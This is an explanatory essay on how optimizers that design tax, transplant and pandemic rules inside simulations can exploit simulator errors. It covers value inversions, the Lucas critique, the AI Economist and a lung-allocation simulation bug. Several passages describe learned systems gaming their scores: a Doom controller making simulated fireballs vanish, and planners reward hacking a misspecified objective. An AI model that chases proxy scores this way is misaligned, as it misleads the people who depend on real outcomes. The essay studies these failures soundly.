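# When optimized public policies exploit errors in simulated people

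## What it means to design rules by optimizing in a simulation

Before a government changes a tax, a benefit or a health rule, its analysts often test the change in a computer model. Officials write a few proposals, the analysts simulate each one, and the officials revise. This can be very slow. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, by Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, reports that the last overhaul of the US rule for allocating donor kidneys took about a decade, during which its designers simulated well over 30 options. An optimizer is a program that searches for the option with the highest score. It can try many thousands of rules on a simulated population and keep the highest-scoring one, but its only evidence about people is how the simulated people behave.

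The *rule* is the public policy being designed, such as a tax schedule or a set of conditions for closing schools. (Machine learning researchers use "policy" for the way an agent acts, so "rule" avoids confusion.) The *planner* is the optimizer that chooses the rule. A *simulated agent* is a program that stands in for a person, firm or local government and responds to the rule. The *agent model* is the assumptions and code that determine how these agents behave, and the *simulator* is the agent model together with the simulated environment and its timing. *Simulated welfare* is the score that the simulator computes and the planner maximizes. It might be tax revenue, average well-being, deaths avoided or a weighted mix, depending on the designer's aims.

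### The problem and the loop

S(r) is the simulated welfare of a rule r, and W(r) is the welfare it would produce in the world. The public wants the rule with the highest W(r). Nobody can observe W(r) without trying the rule on real people, so the planner looks for the rule with the highest S(r) instead. The difference e(r) = S(r) − W(r) is the simulator's error for that rule. Since S(r) = W(r) + e(r), a rule can score highest because it is good or because the simulator overrates it, and the planner cannot tell which from the score alone.

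An error that is the same size for every rule doesn't change their ranking, but errors that differ between rules can. A *value inversion* is a pair of rules in which b is really better than a, but the simulator ranks a higher. It occurs exactly when e(a) − e(b) is larger than W(b) − W(a), that is, when the simulator overrates a relative to b by more than b's real advantage. *Exploitation* means that the planner prefers a rule because of such an error. It doesn't require intent or understanding of the error, only a search that moves towards higher scores.

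Suppose the rule is an income tax. The planner first proposes a schedule, say 10 per cent on low incomes and 35 per cent on high ones, and the simulator runs for simulated months or years under it. In the general form set out in *Large Population Models* (Chopra, 2025), every agent updates its state (its savings, job or health) at each step, based on its present state, its interactions with other agents, its own behaviour and the environment. The environment then changes in response to what the agents did. Some agents follow fixed instructions, while others learn new behaviour as the tax changes. At the end of the run, the program computes simulated welfare. The planner compares it with earlier results, adjusts the schedule in whatever direction seems to raise welfare, and starts the next round. The process stops when welfare no longer improves or the computing budget runs out.

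### How planners search

Reinforcement learning is trial and error guided by a score. The program starts with more or less random actions, and actions that lead to a reward become more likely in similar situations. Brookings' *Can AI model economic choices?* illustrates this with the video game Pong, where the program at first moves its paddle at random, gets a reward for each ball it returns, and eventually returns every ball. For a planner, the action is to set the rule and the reward is simulated welfare. *Neetyabhas* (2026), a framework for finding pandemic rules, notes in its survey of earlier work that some versions of the method suit a choice from a short list, such as schools open or closed, and others suit a setting that can take any value. The planner needs only the simulator's scores, not access to its inner workings, but it usually needs a great many runs.

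Gradient-based design uses the simulator's inner workings to calculate a gradient, which gives the change in the score for a small change in each number in the rule. If every step of the simulator is a smooth function, a program can apply the chain rule backwards from the final score, through every simulated month, to the tax rates, and then adjust all the rates at once to raise the score. Simulators built to allow this are *differentiable*. Human choices are an obstacle because a worker either changes jobs or does not, and a tiny change in a tax rate usually doesn't alter that decision. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) addresses this in a model whose agents stay at a firm, switch to another or found their own. The agents still make definite choices when the model runs forward, and only the gradient calculation replaces each choice with a smooth approximation. The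 paper uses these gradients to fit models to data, but a planner can use the same method to improve a rule. Differentiable simulators can also be very fast. Chopra reports simulating the 8.4 million inhabitants of New York City in 5 minutes, compared with 50 hours for a conventional model.

When the planner is a language model, its prompt describes the goal, the rules tried so far and their scores, and the model proposes the next rule. In the LLM Economist, language models play the taxpayers as well as the planner.

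### Calibration

Any of these planners can only be as good as the simulator's match to the world, and the usual way to secure that match is calibration, the fitting of a simulator to data. A simulator has parameters, which might include how infectious a virus is or how far people cut their hours when taxes rise. Call them θ. Calibration looks for values of θ that make the simulated output compatible with the observed data y. Chopra points out that several sets of values may fit the same data, because the simulation is partly random and the data show only part of what happened. A careful analyst therefore keeps a probability distribution over θ. By Bayes' theorem it is proportional to the probability of the data given θ, multiplied by the plausibility of θ beforehand:

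p(θ | y) ∝ p(y | θ) · p(θ)

For agent-based simulators nobody can normally write down the term p(y | θ), so analysts use methods that avoid calculating it directly.

Different parameter values can fit past data equally well but give different forecasts for a new rule. Suppose infections fell last month. A simulator can reproduce the fall with either a less infectious virus or more cautious people, but the two versions will give quite different forecasts for a rule that pays people to stay at home. Chopra observes that traditional models often combine behaviour and environment in a single parameter, which makes the effect of an intervention hard to isolate.

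Tax models have a related difficulty because tax returns record what people earned but not what they would have earned at another rate. Modelers therefore use estimates of behaviour from earlier research. The Urban-Brookings Tax Policy Center's model, for instance, assumes that reported income falls slightly as marginal rates rise, and falls more among high earners. Brookings describes such models as relatively accurate for changes close to current policy and much harder to assess for drastic ones.

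The *calibrated range* is the set of rules, incomes and circumstances that the data cover. Most of the data describe life under the *status quo rule*, the one now in force. Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, report that their new simulator closely matches national data. That kind of match supports forecasts for rules similar to those in force when the data were collected. It offers much weaker support for forecasts about unfamiliar rules, which an optimizer with few constraints may well propose.

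### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas gave the classic account of this weakness in 1976. His targets were the large statistical models that economists then used to forecast inflation, employment and investment. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, writes the standard model as

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

where y is the state of the economy, x stands for outside influences including the government's settings, ε is random shocks, and θ is a set of fixed numbers estimated from the past. To judge a new policy, analysts changed x and left θ alone. Lucas objected that θ summarizes the decisions of people and firms, and that those decisions depend on what they expect the government to do. If the government changes the way it sets x, then θ changes too. He was willing to suppose that the economists had estimated the old θ perfectly. Their forecasts would still fail, because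 the new policy would bring a new θ. For the same reason, he argued, a good record in short-term forecasting is no evidence that a model can compare policies.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Suppose a machine costs 100 and the credit reduces the price to 90. If firms believe the credit is permanent, they expect the machine to cost 90 next year as well, so they have no reason to buy early. If they expect the credit to lapse, they bring purchases forward to pay 90 now instead of 100 a year later. The forecasts that Lucas examined treated every credit as permanent. With a cost of capital of 14 per cent and depreciation of 15 per cent a year, he calculated that a frequent but always short-lived credit would have about 7 times the forecast effect on investment. A credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one would have about 4.5 times the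 forecast effect. Lucas expected these ratios to shrink somewhat in a model that gave firms more time to adjust, but errors of roughly that size would make any comparison between rules unreliable.

Lucas thought people's responses become predictable when the government follows a stable rule that they know and understand. A planner's rule can meet that condition if it is simple enough to explain.

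Simulators with individual agents represent how people adapt, so Chopra presents them as an answer to the critique. How well they answer it depends on which adaptations the agent model includes. If the code gives a simulated firm no way to bring a purchase forward, the firm will never do so, whatever the tax credit.

### An invented example: the alternating tax

In this invented example, each worker in a country earns 50,000 a year and pays 30 per cent of it in tax. The state spends 500 per worker in each year it collects the tax. The planner's score is the total revenue per worker over two years, minus collection costs. The simulated workers earn 50,000 every year and cannot postpone any of it.

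After many rounds, the planner arrives at a strange rule of no tax in odd years and 60 per cent in even years. In the simulator, each worker still pays 30,000 over two years but the state collects only once, so the new rule appears to raise the same money more cheaply.

Real workers would ask their employers to pay the December bonus in January, and the self-employed would send their invoices late. Suppose they move half of the taxed year's pay into an untaxed year.

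| Per worker, over two years | 30% every year | 0% and 60% in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Tax paid in the simulator | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Cost of collection | 1,000 | 500 |
| Score in the simulator | 29,000 | 29,500 |
| Score if workers move half of the taxed year's pay | 29,000 | 14,500 |

In the simulator, the alternating tax raises 500 more than the alternative, but in reality it raises 14,500 less. This is a value inversion. The alternating tax loses its lead once each worker shifts about 833 of income, less than 2 per cent of a year's pay. Workers keep the missing money, but the state must then raise rates or cut services to replace it.

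Calibration would not have caught the mistake. Under a steady 30 per cent tax, nobody gains by moving pay from one year to the next, so the data don't show that people can. The simulator might fit those data perfectly, with every parameter correct. It has a *structural error*, meaning one in the form of the model, and more data from the same years would not remove it. When an agent model does let agents time their income, they may learn to avoid tax this way without prompting, as high earners did in the simulated economy that Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) built for *The AI Economist*.

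### What the method has been used for

Most of the work so far is research. Tilbury (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Economic Policy*, lists studies of income taxes, interest rates, electricity markets and the allocation of cash in payment systems, and notes that policymakers had been slow to adopt even ordinary agent-based models. Zheng and colleagues explicitly warn against applying their tax results to the real world. More recent projects often use simulated people to compare or test human-written proposals. *Economic Policy for AGI*, from Google DeepMind, assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax measures with an automated multi-agent method. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public*, from September 2026, describes AI personas that help officials find blind spots in the wording of public messages.

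The closest known case of an adopted rule is the national point system that has ranked American patients waiting for a lung since 9 March 2023. Each patient's score is a weighted sum of attributes such as medical urgency, expected survival after the transplant and distance from the donor hospital. The United Network for Organ Sharing, which then ran the national transplant network under a federal contract, developed the system with a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Papalexopoulos and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict a simulator's output for any set of weights, then used the predictions to optimize the weights. In their simulations, about 20 per cent fewer patients died on the waiting list.

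*Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes a process in which a committee, rather than the optimizer, made the final decision. The committee debated the trade-offs and chose weights that the analysis had highlighted. For example, it gave placement efficiency a weight of 10 per cent because a lower weight lengthened journeys without saving many more lives. It also used the analysis to help justify a low weight for blood type.

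That last choice went wrong. Patients with blood type O can normally receive lungs only from type O donors, so they are hard to match. Swanner's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) reports that the national transplant registry's 2021 simulation let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. Type O patients therefore did well under every simulated option, and the committee saw no need to give them more points. In the first three months of the new rule, transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276, while those for every other blood type rose. Only the simulation had this error; the live system screened out incompatible donors correctly, according to *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*, a notice from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network.

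The bug misled the committee, but none of these accounts shows that it caused the optimizer to settle on a low blood-type weight, so in that respect this is a weaker case than the alternating tax. The bug also concerned organ matching, not anyone's behaviour. The network corrected the rule on 27 September 2023, raising the points for type O from 0.455 to 5 out of 100. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the corrected points had been in force from the start, about 58 more type O patients would have received lungs in those six and a half months. Fewer patients of other types would have received them, and total deaths on the waiting list would have been about the same.

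## How to tell exploitation from a real improvement

Exploitation is an error in how the simulator ranks rules, so detecting it requires comparing forecasts with outcomes for the adopted rule and at least one alternative. If a simulator overstates the revenue from every tax schedule by a fifth, the adopted schedule will raise less than forecast, but the simulator will still rank the schedules correctly by revenue.

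### The definition

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives an exact definition, using the standard mathematical model of decisions over time. At each step, the world is in one of a finite number of states, and the decision-maker takes an action and receives a reward. A *transition model*, T, gives the probability of each possible next state. In a tax problem, the state might be everyone's income and savings and the action this year's rates, so T includes how people respond. The value of a rule r, written J(r; T), is the expected total of all rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1.

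Let T be the real transition model and T′ the simulator's. The two are *exploitable* on a set of rules if the set contains rules a and b such that

J(b; T) > J(a; T) and J(a; T′) > J(b; T′)

This is a value inversion in which both sides use the same rewards, so only the transitions can be at fault.

The definition is strict because one inverted pair anywhere in the set meets it, even if the planner never proposes either rule and the difference in value is tiny. Someone judging a finished rule will care mostly about one pair, the new rule and the status quo rule. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which deals with badly chosen scores, uses a similar standard, under which optimization has failed if its result has a lower true value than a baseline, such as typical human driving. This standard is practical but lenient, since a new tax could beat the old one and still be worse than an option the planner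 rejected because of an error.

### The origin in model-based reinforcement learning

The idea of model exploitation comes from engineering, specifically model-based reinforcement learning. In this method, a program learns a model of its surroundings from recorded experience and then trains inside that model, which greatly reduces trial and error in the real environment. Researchers had worried since at least the early 2010s about bias in such models and about errors that compound from step to step. "Model exploitation" became an established term only after 2018, partly because of an experiment with a video game.

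In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. They recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained a neural network to predict the next frame, in compressed form, and whether the player would die. A small controller then learned to dodge entirely inside the network's imitation of the game. In early trials, it learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all in some games and made fireballs vanish as they began to form, which doesn't work in the real game.

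Ha and Schmidhuber responded by adding randomness to each predicted frame, using a setting called temperature to control the amount. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
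| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | not tested | 210 |

At low temperature, the controllers played almost perfectly inside the model but no better than random in the actual game. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and the controller did better in the game than in the model. Selecting the controller with the highest score in its own model would have meant choosing the one that did worst of the five in the game.

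The vanishing fireballs are a clearer case of exploitation than the lowest temperature, because the controller earned its score by moving in a particular way that does not work in the real game. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fire, whatever the controller does, so nearly every way of playing scores about 2,100 and the scores are almost useless for comparing them.

Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that the controller drifted into situations that differed from the recorded games and that the model predicted wrongly. The controller could also read the model's internal state, which a player who sees only the screen cannot do. A planner that uses gradients has similar access to its simulator's internal workings.

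*RENEW* (2026) still describes model exploitation as the central vulnerability of model-based reinforcement learning. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on one balancing task. It suggests that the differences are small because its program looks just a few steps ahead and replans at every step, which is more often than a government could rewrite its tax code.

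### Wrong behaviour, wrong measure and gaming

An optimized rule can disappoint for reasons other than exploitation, and the remedies differ. Write J(r; T, R) for the value of rule r when T is the transition model and R is the reward, or welfare measure. Real welfare W(r) is then J(r; T, R), and simulated welfare S(r) is J(r; T′, R′), where R′ is the measure that the designers wrote down. The simulator's error for a rule splits into two parts:

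e(r) = [J(r; T′, R′) − J(r; T, R′)] + [J(r; T, R′) − J(r; T, R)]

The first bracket is the error from wrong transitions, including wrong behaviour, and an inversion caused by this error is exploitation. The second is the error from a wrong measure, and an inversion caused by that error is *reward hacking*. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as this kind of inversion between two reward functions in one fixed environment. If both brackets are zero, the simulator is right about the rule, even if the people in it cheat.

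*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes a field experiment in Kenya in which a model got people's behaviour wrong. The researchers built an app that guesses facts about people, such as their income, from how they use their phones. They offered 1,557 people money if the app classified them as, say, high earners. The standard method picks the formula that best fits phone use recorded before anyone had a reason to change it, so it assumes that people won't respond. When participants knew how that formula worked, its accuracy fell by 23 per cent on average. The researchers had also measured how hard each habit is to change (outgoing texts are easy, incoming calls are hard) and built a second formula that allowed for this. Its accuracy fell by only about 8 per cent. The second formula fits the original data less well but classified people more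 accurately in the experiment, so the ranking of the two formulas reversed (a value inversion) once real people could respond to them.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) give an example of a wrong measure in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained planners to tighten or loosen social distancing in a simulated population based on data from Austin, Texas. The planners were scored on public health and the economy, but the researchers' true objective also included political cost. Planners with larger neural networks imposed restrictions earlier, before intensive-care wards began to fill. They scored well because they kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but they did worse on the true objective. This would happen even if the simulated infections were perfectly accurate.

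Gaming that the simulator already includes is neither exploitation nor reward hacking. In July 2015 the British government announced that tax rates on dividends would rise by 7.5 percentage points the following April. Company owners can often choose when to pay themselves, and they had about eight months to do so at the old rates. The official costing assumed that they would bring forward £7.6 billion in dividends. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the country's fiscal forecaster, later put the figure at £10.7 billion in *The effect of dividend forestalling on self assessment receipts* (2017). It estimated that the early announcement saved taxpayers about £0.8 billion, roughly a seventh of which went to 100 people. The forecast already included £7.6 billion of this gaming. The remaining £3.1 billion was an error about behaviour, and it would count as exploitation only if it had made this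 reform rank above a better one, such as the same increase without notice.

A designer can check for a wrong measure by scoring the same simulated runs with a second measure that includes what the first left out. If the ranking of policies changes, the choice of measure matters. This check won't expose a wrong agent model, because both measures score the same faulty behaviour.

*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested the two faults separately. The researchers trained traffic-light controllers in one simulator and used a second, altered simulator in place of the real world. In some tests they changed only how vehicles move, such as in rain or snow. In others they changed only the objective, such as by giving more weight to emissions or near-collisions. Both changes hurt performance. When the objective was wrong, only a remedy that estimated the hidden objective did better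 than doing nothing. That remedy had an advantage, because it could always fall back on the original controller. These tests measured how far performance fell, so they don't show whether any ranking reversed.

### Why a large set of rules always contains an inversion

The main theorem of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that, on a large set of rules, a simulator must rank some worse rule above a better one unless it gives every rule the same score or ranks them all in their true order. "Large" means that the set contains an open subset, a region in which every setting of a rule can be adjusted slightly in any direction. A simulator that distinguishes some rules but gives equal scores to others that really differ must therefore also rank some pair backwards.

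The proof compares two gradients at the same rule, one for simulated value and one for real value. Suppose an invented tax has two rates. In the simulator, an extra point on the top rate adds 3 to welfare and an extra point on the basic rate adds 1. The real effects are 2 and 1, so the simulator gets both signs right and overstates only the effect of the top rate. Yet raising the top rate by 2 points and cutting the basic rate by 5 increases simulated welfare by 6 − 5 = 1 and reduces real welfare by 5 − 4 = 1. A trade like this exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions.

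The remaining possibility is that the gradients point the same way throughout some region. In this setting, value is always a ratio of polynomials in the probabilities that make up the rule. If the gradients of two such functions point the same way throughout one small region, they do so everywhere, and the two rankings are identical.

Considering only good rules doesn't help, because the theorem also holds for the set of all rules whose value is within a given distance of the best, however small that distance is.

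The theorem sets no minimum size for the inversion and doesn't establish how likely a planner is to find it. It also assumes that rules can set a separate probability for every action in every state, so it does not strictly cover a tax schedule with only a handful of rates. The arithmetic of the two-rate example does apply to such a schedule, as long as the planner can adjust at least two numbers freely.

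### Short menus

A committee choosing among five written options has a finite menu, which contains no open subset. This is somewhat reassuring about reward hacking, because Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite menu there is a measure that differs from the true one, still distinguishes between some of the options, and never reverses the true ranking. (The 2026 paper adds a minor technical condition.) In their example, a robot can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true ranking, but one that counts only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together.

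There is no such general guarantee for simulators. It would have to supply a simulator whose ranking differs harmlessly from the true one, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample in which no simulator does. In an economic version of it, the economy is in either a boom or a slump, and each has one right response. The menu has three rules: always respond correctly, always respond wrongly, and always respond as if the economy were in a boom. The first earns 1 in every period, the second earns 0, and the third falls in between, whatever the simulator assumes about how booms and slumps follow each other. Every simulator, however bad, therefore gives the same ranking as the true one.

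The paper leaves open whether some other condition would make finite menus safe. A short menu has fewer pairs to check, but being short doesn't prove it safe, since the alternating tax won on a menu of two.

### Rewriting exploitation as reward hacking

Any case of exploitation can be expressed mathematically as reward hacking. Let F(r) list how often each action occurs in each state under rule r in the real world, with later occurrences counting for less. The value of a rule is then the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its reward. Suppose rule b is better in the real world but the simulator ranks rule a higher. Define a new reward equal to F(a) − F(b). Under this reward and real transitions, a beats b by the squared length of F(a) − F(b), which is always positive. The wrong reward therefore reverses the true ranking of a and b, as the wrong simulator did.

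Changing the measure can reverse the ranking of two policies in a way that no faulty simulator can reproduce. Suppose one measure counts the inspections a government carries out and another counts the advice letters it sends. The two measures will rank an inspection campaign and a letter campaign in opposite orders. Both depend only on what the government does, so mistakes about how firms respond can't change either score.

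The rewriting helps little with repairs, because whoever builds the new reward must already know which pair the simulator inverts. But it is a reason to try methods from research on reward hacking, such as curves that compare a proxy score with the true score as optimization continues.

### The safe horizon

Small inversions may not matter in practice. Suppose a designer sets a tolerance ε and worries only about pairs in which a beats b by more than ε in the simulator while b beats a by more than ε in the world. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1. The same paper proves that no such pair exists, in any set of rules, if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

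H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/d)] / 2

The effective horizon is roughly the number of steps that count, so it is 10 when γ = 0.9. The model error d is the largest difference between the simulator's probability for any event at the next step and the true probability, across all states and actions. If d is 0.01, the simulator's next-step probabilities are never wrong by more than one percentage point.

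The proof starts from a known limit on how far the simulated value of a single rule can be from its real value. With an effective horizon of h steps, that limit is

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)d)

A pair can break the tolerance only if the errors on a and b add up to more than 2ε, which is impossible when B is at most ε. H is the horizon at which B equals ε.

With ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√d. An error of d = 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and d = 0.04 gives 6. No rule can earn more than 11 over an effective horizon of 11 steps, so a tolerance of 1 is about 9 per cent of the maximum. Longer horizons require much smaller errors. With monthly steps and a discount of 1 per cent a month, the effective horizon is 100, and even a tolerance of 10 requires d to be no more than about 0.001. It is hard to see how tax records or surveys could show that the error is this small in every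 situation a population might face.

Because d is a worst case, one missing response can use up the whole allowance. In the alternating-tax example, real workers would certainly shift their pay, but the simulator gave that response zero probability. So d is 1, and the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 is only 2 steps.

A horizon longer than H does not prove that anything is wrong. The paper compares the formula with some small examples at an effective horizon of 10. For two simulators, the theoretical limit was close to 9, but the largest inversion in the ranking was 0.66 for the less accurate one (d = 0.81) and 4.35 for the more accurate one (d = 0.64). An overall accuracy figure is therefore a poor substitute for checking the ranking itself.

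### Rules that people anticipate

These results assume a finite number of states and a transition model that stays the same under every rule. The first assumption is fairly harmless, since a program that rounds incomes to the nearest pound and caps them has finitely many states. The second is a poor fit for public policy.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) builds on Lucas's point about expectations with the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. But once houses are there, the best response is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government then pays for the levees. A simulator fitted to years in which the government refused to build levees would underestimate the cost of a rule that protects every house, because few people moved to the plain in those years and more people would if the rule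 were adopted.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studies problems in which transitions and rewards depend on the chosen policy. In our notation, T becomes T(r), the transition model that results from rule r. The definition of a value inversion still applies, because each rule still has one real value and one simulated value. The proof that inversions are inevitable no longer holds in general, because a slight change in the rule may now make value jump. Mandal notes that such jumps are common where several agents keep adjusting to one another.

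The safe-horizon formula still holds in a weaker form, because its proof deals with one rule at a time. The error d must then be the largest across all candidate rules, states and actions. Data collected under the status quo rule can't establish the error for a rule nobody has tried.

Refitting the model after each change of rule and optimizing again may not fix the problem. Kydland and Prescott tried this on several model economies. In most of them, the process settled on a rule that was worse than the best one available. In some, it never settled, and the repeated corrections made the economy less stable.

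## Whether agents that relearn under each rule solve the problem

The simulated workers in the alternating-tax example behaved the same way whatever the tax. An obvious remedy is to let agents relearn as the planner changes the rule. Relearning covers every response that the agents' goals, actions and information allow. It doesn't correct errors in those goals, actions or information, and a planner can exploit those errors too.

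Agents with fixed behaviour leave many more responses open to exploitation, but an analyst can read their instructions and look for what is missing. The instructions can also include habits that a perfectly rational agent would never learn. Agents trained by reinforcement learning adapt, but nobody writes their behaviour down, and it depends on how well the training went. Language models can reason about a new tax from a description. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) gives this as a reason to think they are less exposed to the Lucas critique, but they can portray people as caricatures.

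### The AI Economist

The best-known attempt at relearning is Zheng and colleagues' AI Economist. Its main economy is a small grid world called Gather-Trade-Build, where 4 or 10 agents collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Builders earn between 10 and 30 coins per house, depending on their skill. Each run lasts 10 tax years of 100 time steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end it shares the revenue equally among the agents.

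An agent with C coins after tax, who has done a total amount of work L, has utility

u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L

where η is positive and sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. The planner maximizes one of two welfare measures. The utilitarian measure averages the agents' utilities, with more weight on the poor. The other multiplies equality (which is 1 when everyone has the same amount) by productivity, the total the agents earn.

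Agents learn to maximize their own utility under the current taxes, while the planner learns which taxes maximize welfare given how the agents behave. Learning at both levels is unstable because each change in the taxes changes what the agents should do, and badly trained agents give the planner misleading scores. An agent that is still experimenting also works hard for little income, so it may learn to do nothing.

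Zheng and colleagues trained the agents on a curriculum, a schedule that starts with easy problems. For the first 50 million steps there was no tax, and the utility agents lost by working rose gradually. Training then continued for a billion steps with taxes, and the maximum tax rate rose gradually. The planner at first set rates largely at random, so that the agents would learn to respond to many different taxes before it began to optimize. When the planner began optimizing too early, it failed to improve welfare.

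The researchers first tried the method on a problem with a known answer, a one-step economy in which 100 agents each choose once how much to work and no agent's choice affects another's. In 2001, the economist Emmanuel Saez published a formula for the optimal tax in this setting, and the AI Economist arrived at nearly the same tax rates and welfare. This is good evidence that the training works in a simple case, but it is no evidence about real workers, because the formula and the simulator make the same assumptions about them.

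In Gather-Trade-Build, the learned taxes beat the Saez tax, which the researchers had tuned to perform as well as possible in each scenario. With 4 agents, the gain was about 8 per cent on the utilitarian measure and 12 per cent on equality times productivity. With 10 agents, the gains were about 2 per cent and 8.6 per cent. The learned taxes also beat no tax and a stylized US federal income tax in all six scenarios, although one lead over the federal tax was not statistically significant. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, calls the result "suggestive rather than decisive", because it depends on the choice of welfare measure and on the assumption that people respond only in ways the simulator includes.

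### The claim of immunity to the Lucas critique

Zheng and colleagues write that their framework, the AI Economist, "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because its agents adapt along with the policy. *ABIDES-Economist* (2024), which describes another economic simulator, also presents learning by all agents as a way to address the critique. Learning does address part of Lucas's argument, because the AI Economist's agents can change their decision rules when taxes change. But they will respond to a new tax as real people would only if several other assumptions hold.

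One assumption is that the agents have finished learning. Rawat notes that the study never specifies the equilibrium that joint training is supposed to reach. He adds that in most of this literature, convergence means only that training has stopped changing behaviour. Even agents that have finished learning may be poor stand-ins for taxpayers. A billion training steps are equivalent to at least a million ten-year careers. Real people face a tax reform without such practice, so in its first few years they could behave quite differently from the agents.

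The agents' goals must also match people's. In a 2021 preprint of the study, Zheng and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning avoids the problems of ad hoc behavioural rules. The agents learn their own behaviour, but the researchers still wrote the utility function and set how much each kind of work lowers utility. They adjusted these settings until incomes under the stylized federal tax roughly matched the US distribution in 2018. A match under that tax doesn't show how much less people would work under a very different one.

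The agents' goals also determine how patient they are. With a discount factor of 0.998 per step, they value a gain in utility one tax year ahead about 18 per cent less than the same gain now. The researchers chose this discount factor for practical reasons, not from evidence about how people weigh the future. If real people are more patient than the agents, the simulation could make a tax that delays its highest rates look better than it is, because the agents would prepare too little for them.

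Missing actions are easier to spot. The agents can move, gather, trade, build or stay idle, and Zheng and colleagues state that they cannot hide income from the planner, although they can shift it between tax years. Suppose that real workers report all their income when the tax rate is 35 per cent but hide 40 per cent of it when the rate is 50 per cent. For every 100 coins earned, the lower rate then raises 35 coins and the higher rate raises 30. A simulator without evasion would predict 50 coins at the higher rate, and more training would not correct the error because the agents still could not hide income.

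Finally, the agents may know more about their taxes than real people would. Each one sees the full list of tax rates and the rate that applies to its next coin. The schedule learned with 4 agents is odd, with the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest in the brackets on either side. People who know only roughly what they pay will not respond to those steps as precisely as the agents do. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their taxes may be harder to explain than simpler ones, and Lucas expected predictable responses only to rules that people understand.

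For a similar reason, the researchers warn against applying their results to the real world. They write that Gather-Trade-Build omits many of the opportunities, costs and decisions that real people face.

### Adaptation or fit to quirks

Two of the study's results can be read either as strengths of the method or as signs of exploitation. The first is how much the learned taxes vary. Zheng and colleagues trained the planner repeatedly in 12 settings, which combined six scenarios (differing in map, number of agents and starting positions) with the two welfare measures. The median distance between tax schedules was 0.15 for runs that differed only in random seed and 0.57 for runs in different settings. If this is the usual straight-line distance over the seven rates, these figures are equivalent to differences of about 6 and 22 percentage points in every bracket.

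The researchers regard this as evidence that the method adapts. Different economies need different taxes, and some of the variation comes from the change of welfare measure. But some depends on details of the simulated map that have no obvious counterpart in a real economy, so a finance ministry couldn't tell which version its country resembles. On one type of map, water separates a half with wood and stone from a half with only stone. When the planner maximized equality times productivity and the two most skilled agents started in the richer half, it taxed incomes below 84 coins more than incomes of 204 to 510. When those two agents started in the poorer half, it did the reverse.

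The agreement between seeds rules out the possibility that the taxes are mostly random noise from training. It can't distinguish adaptation from a fit to quirks, because every run in a setting uses the same map and curriculum. A better test would apply each learned schedule to the other maps. If a schedule still beat the Saez tax there, it would reflect something more general than the layout it was trained on.

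The other result concerns elasticity, the percentage by which income rises when the share of pay that people keep after tax rises by 1 per cent. The Saez formula for the tax rate at income z is

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z)·e(z))

Here G(z) is the average weight that the welfare measure gives to people earning more than z, a(z) measures how quickly higher incomes become rare, and e(z) is the elasticity. A higher elasticity means a lower tax rate. With invented values of 0.3 for G and 2 for a, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a rate of 29 per cent, and an elasticity of 3 gives 10 per cent.

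In the study, the researchers trained 4 agents under a range of flat taxes and estimated the elasticity by regression, as an economist might with real data. They got about 0.87. They then tried many elasticities in the formula and found that welfare was highest at about 3.

Their main explanation is that the formula treats each person's response as independent, but these agents trade with one another. When the tax on the second-highest bracket rises, the most skilled builder buys less wood and stone. Prices fall, and the two least skilled agents lose income even though they earn far too little to pay the higher rate. This effect occurs in the simulator, and something like it surely happens in actual economies. But it may not account for the whole gap, because the regression used the agents' combined income, which already includes some of the effects agents have on one another.

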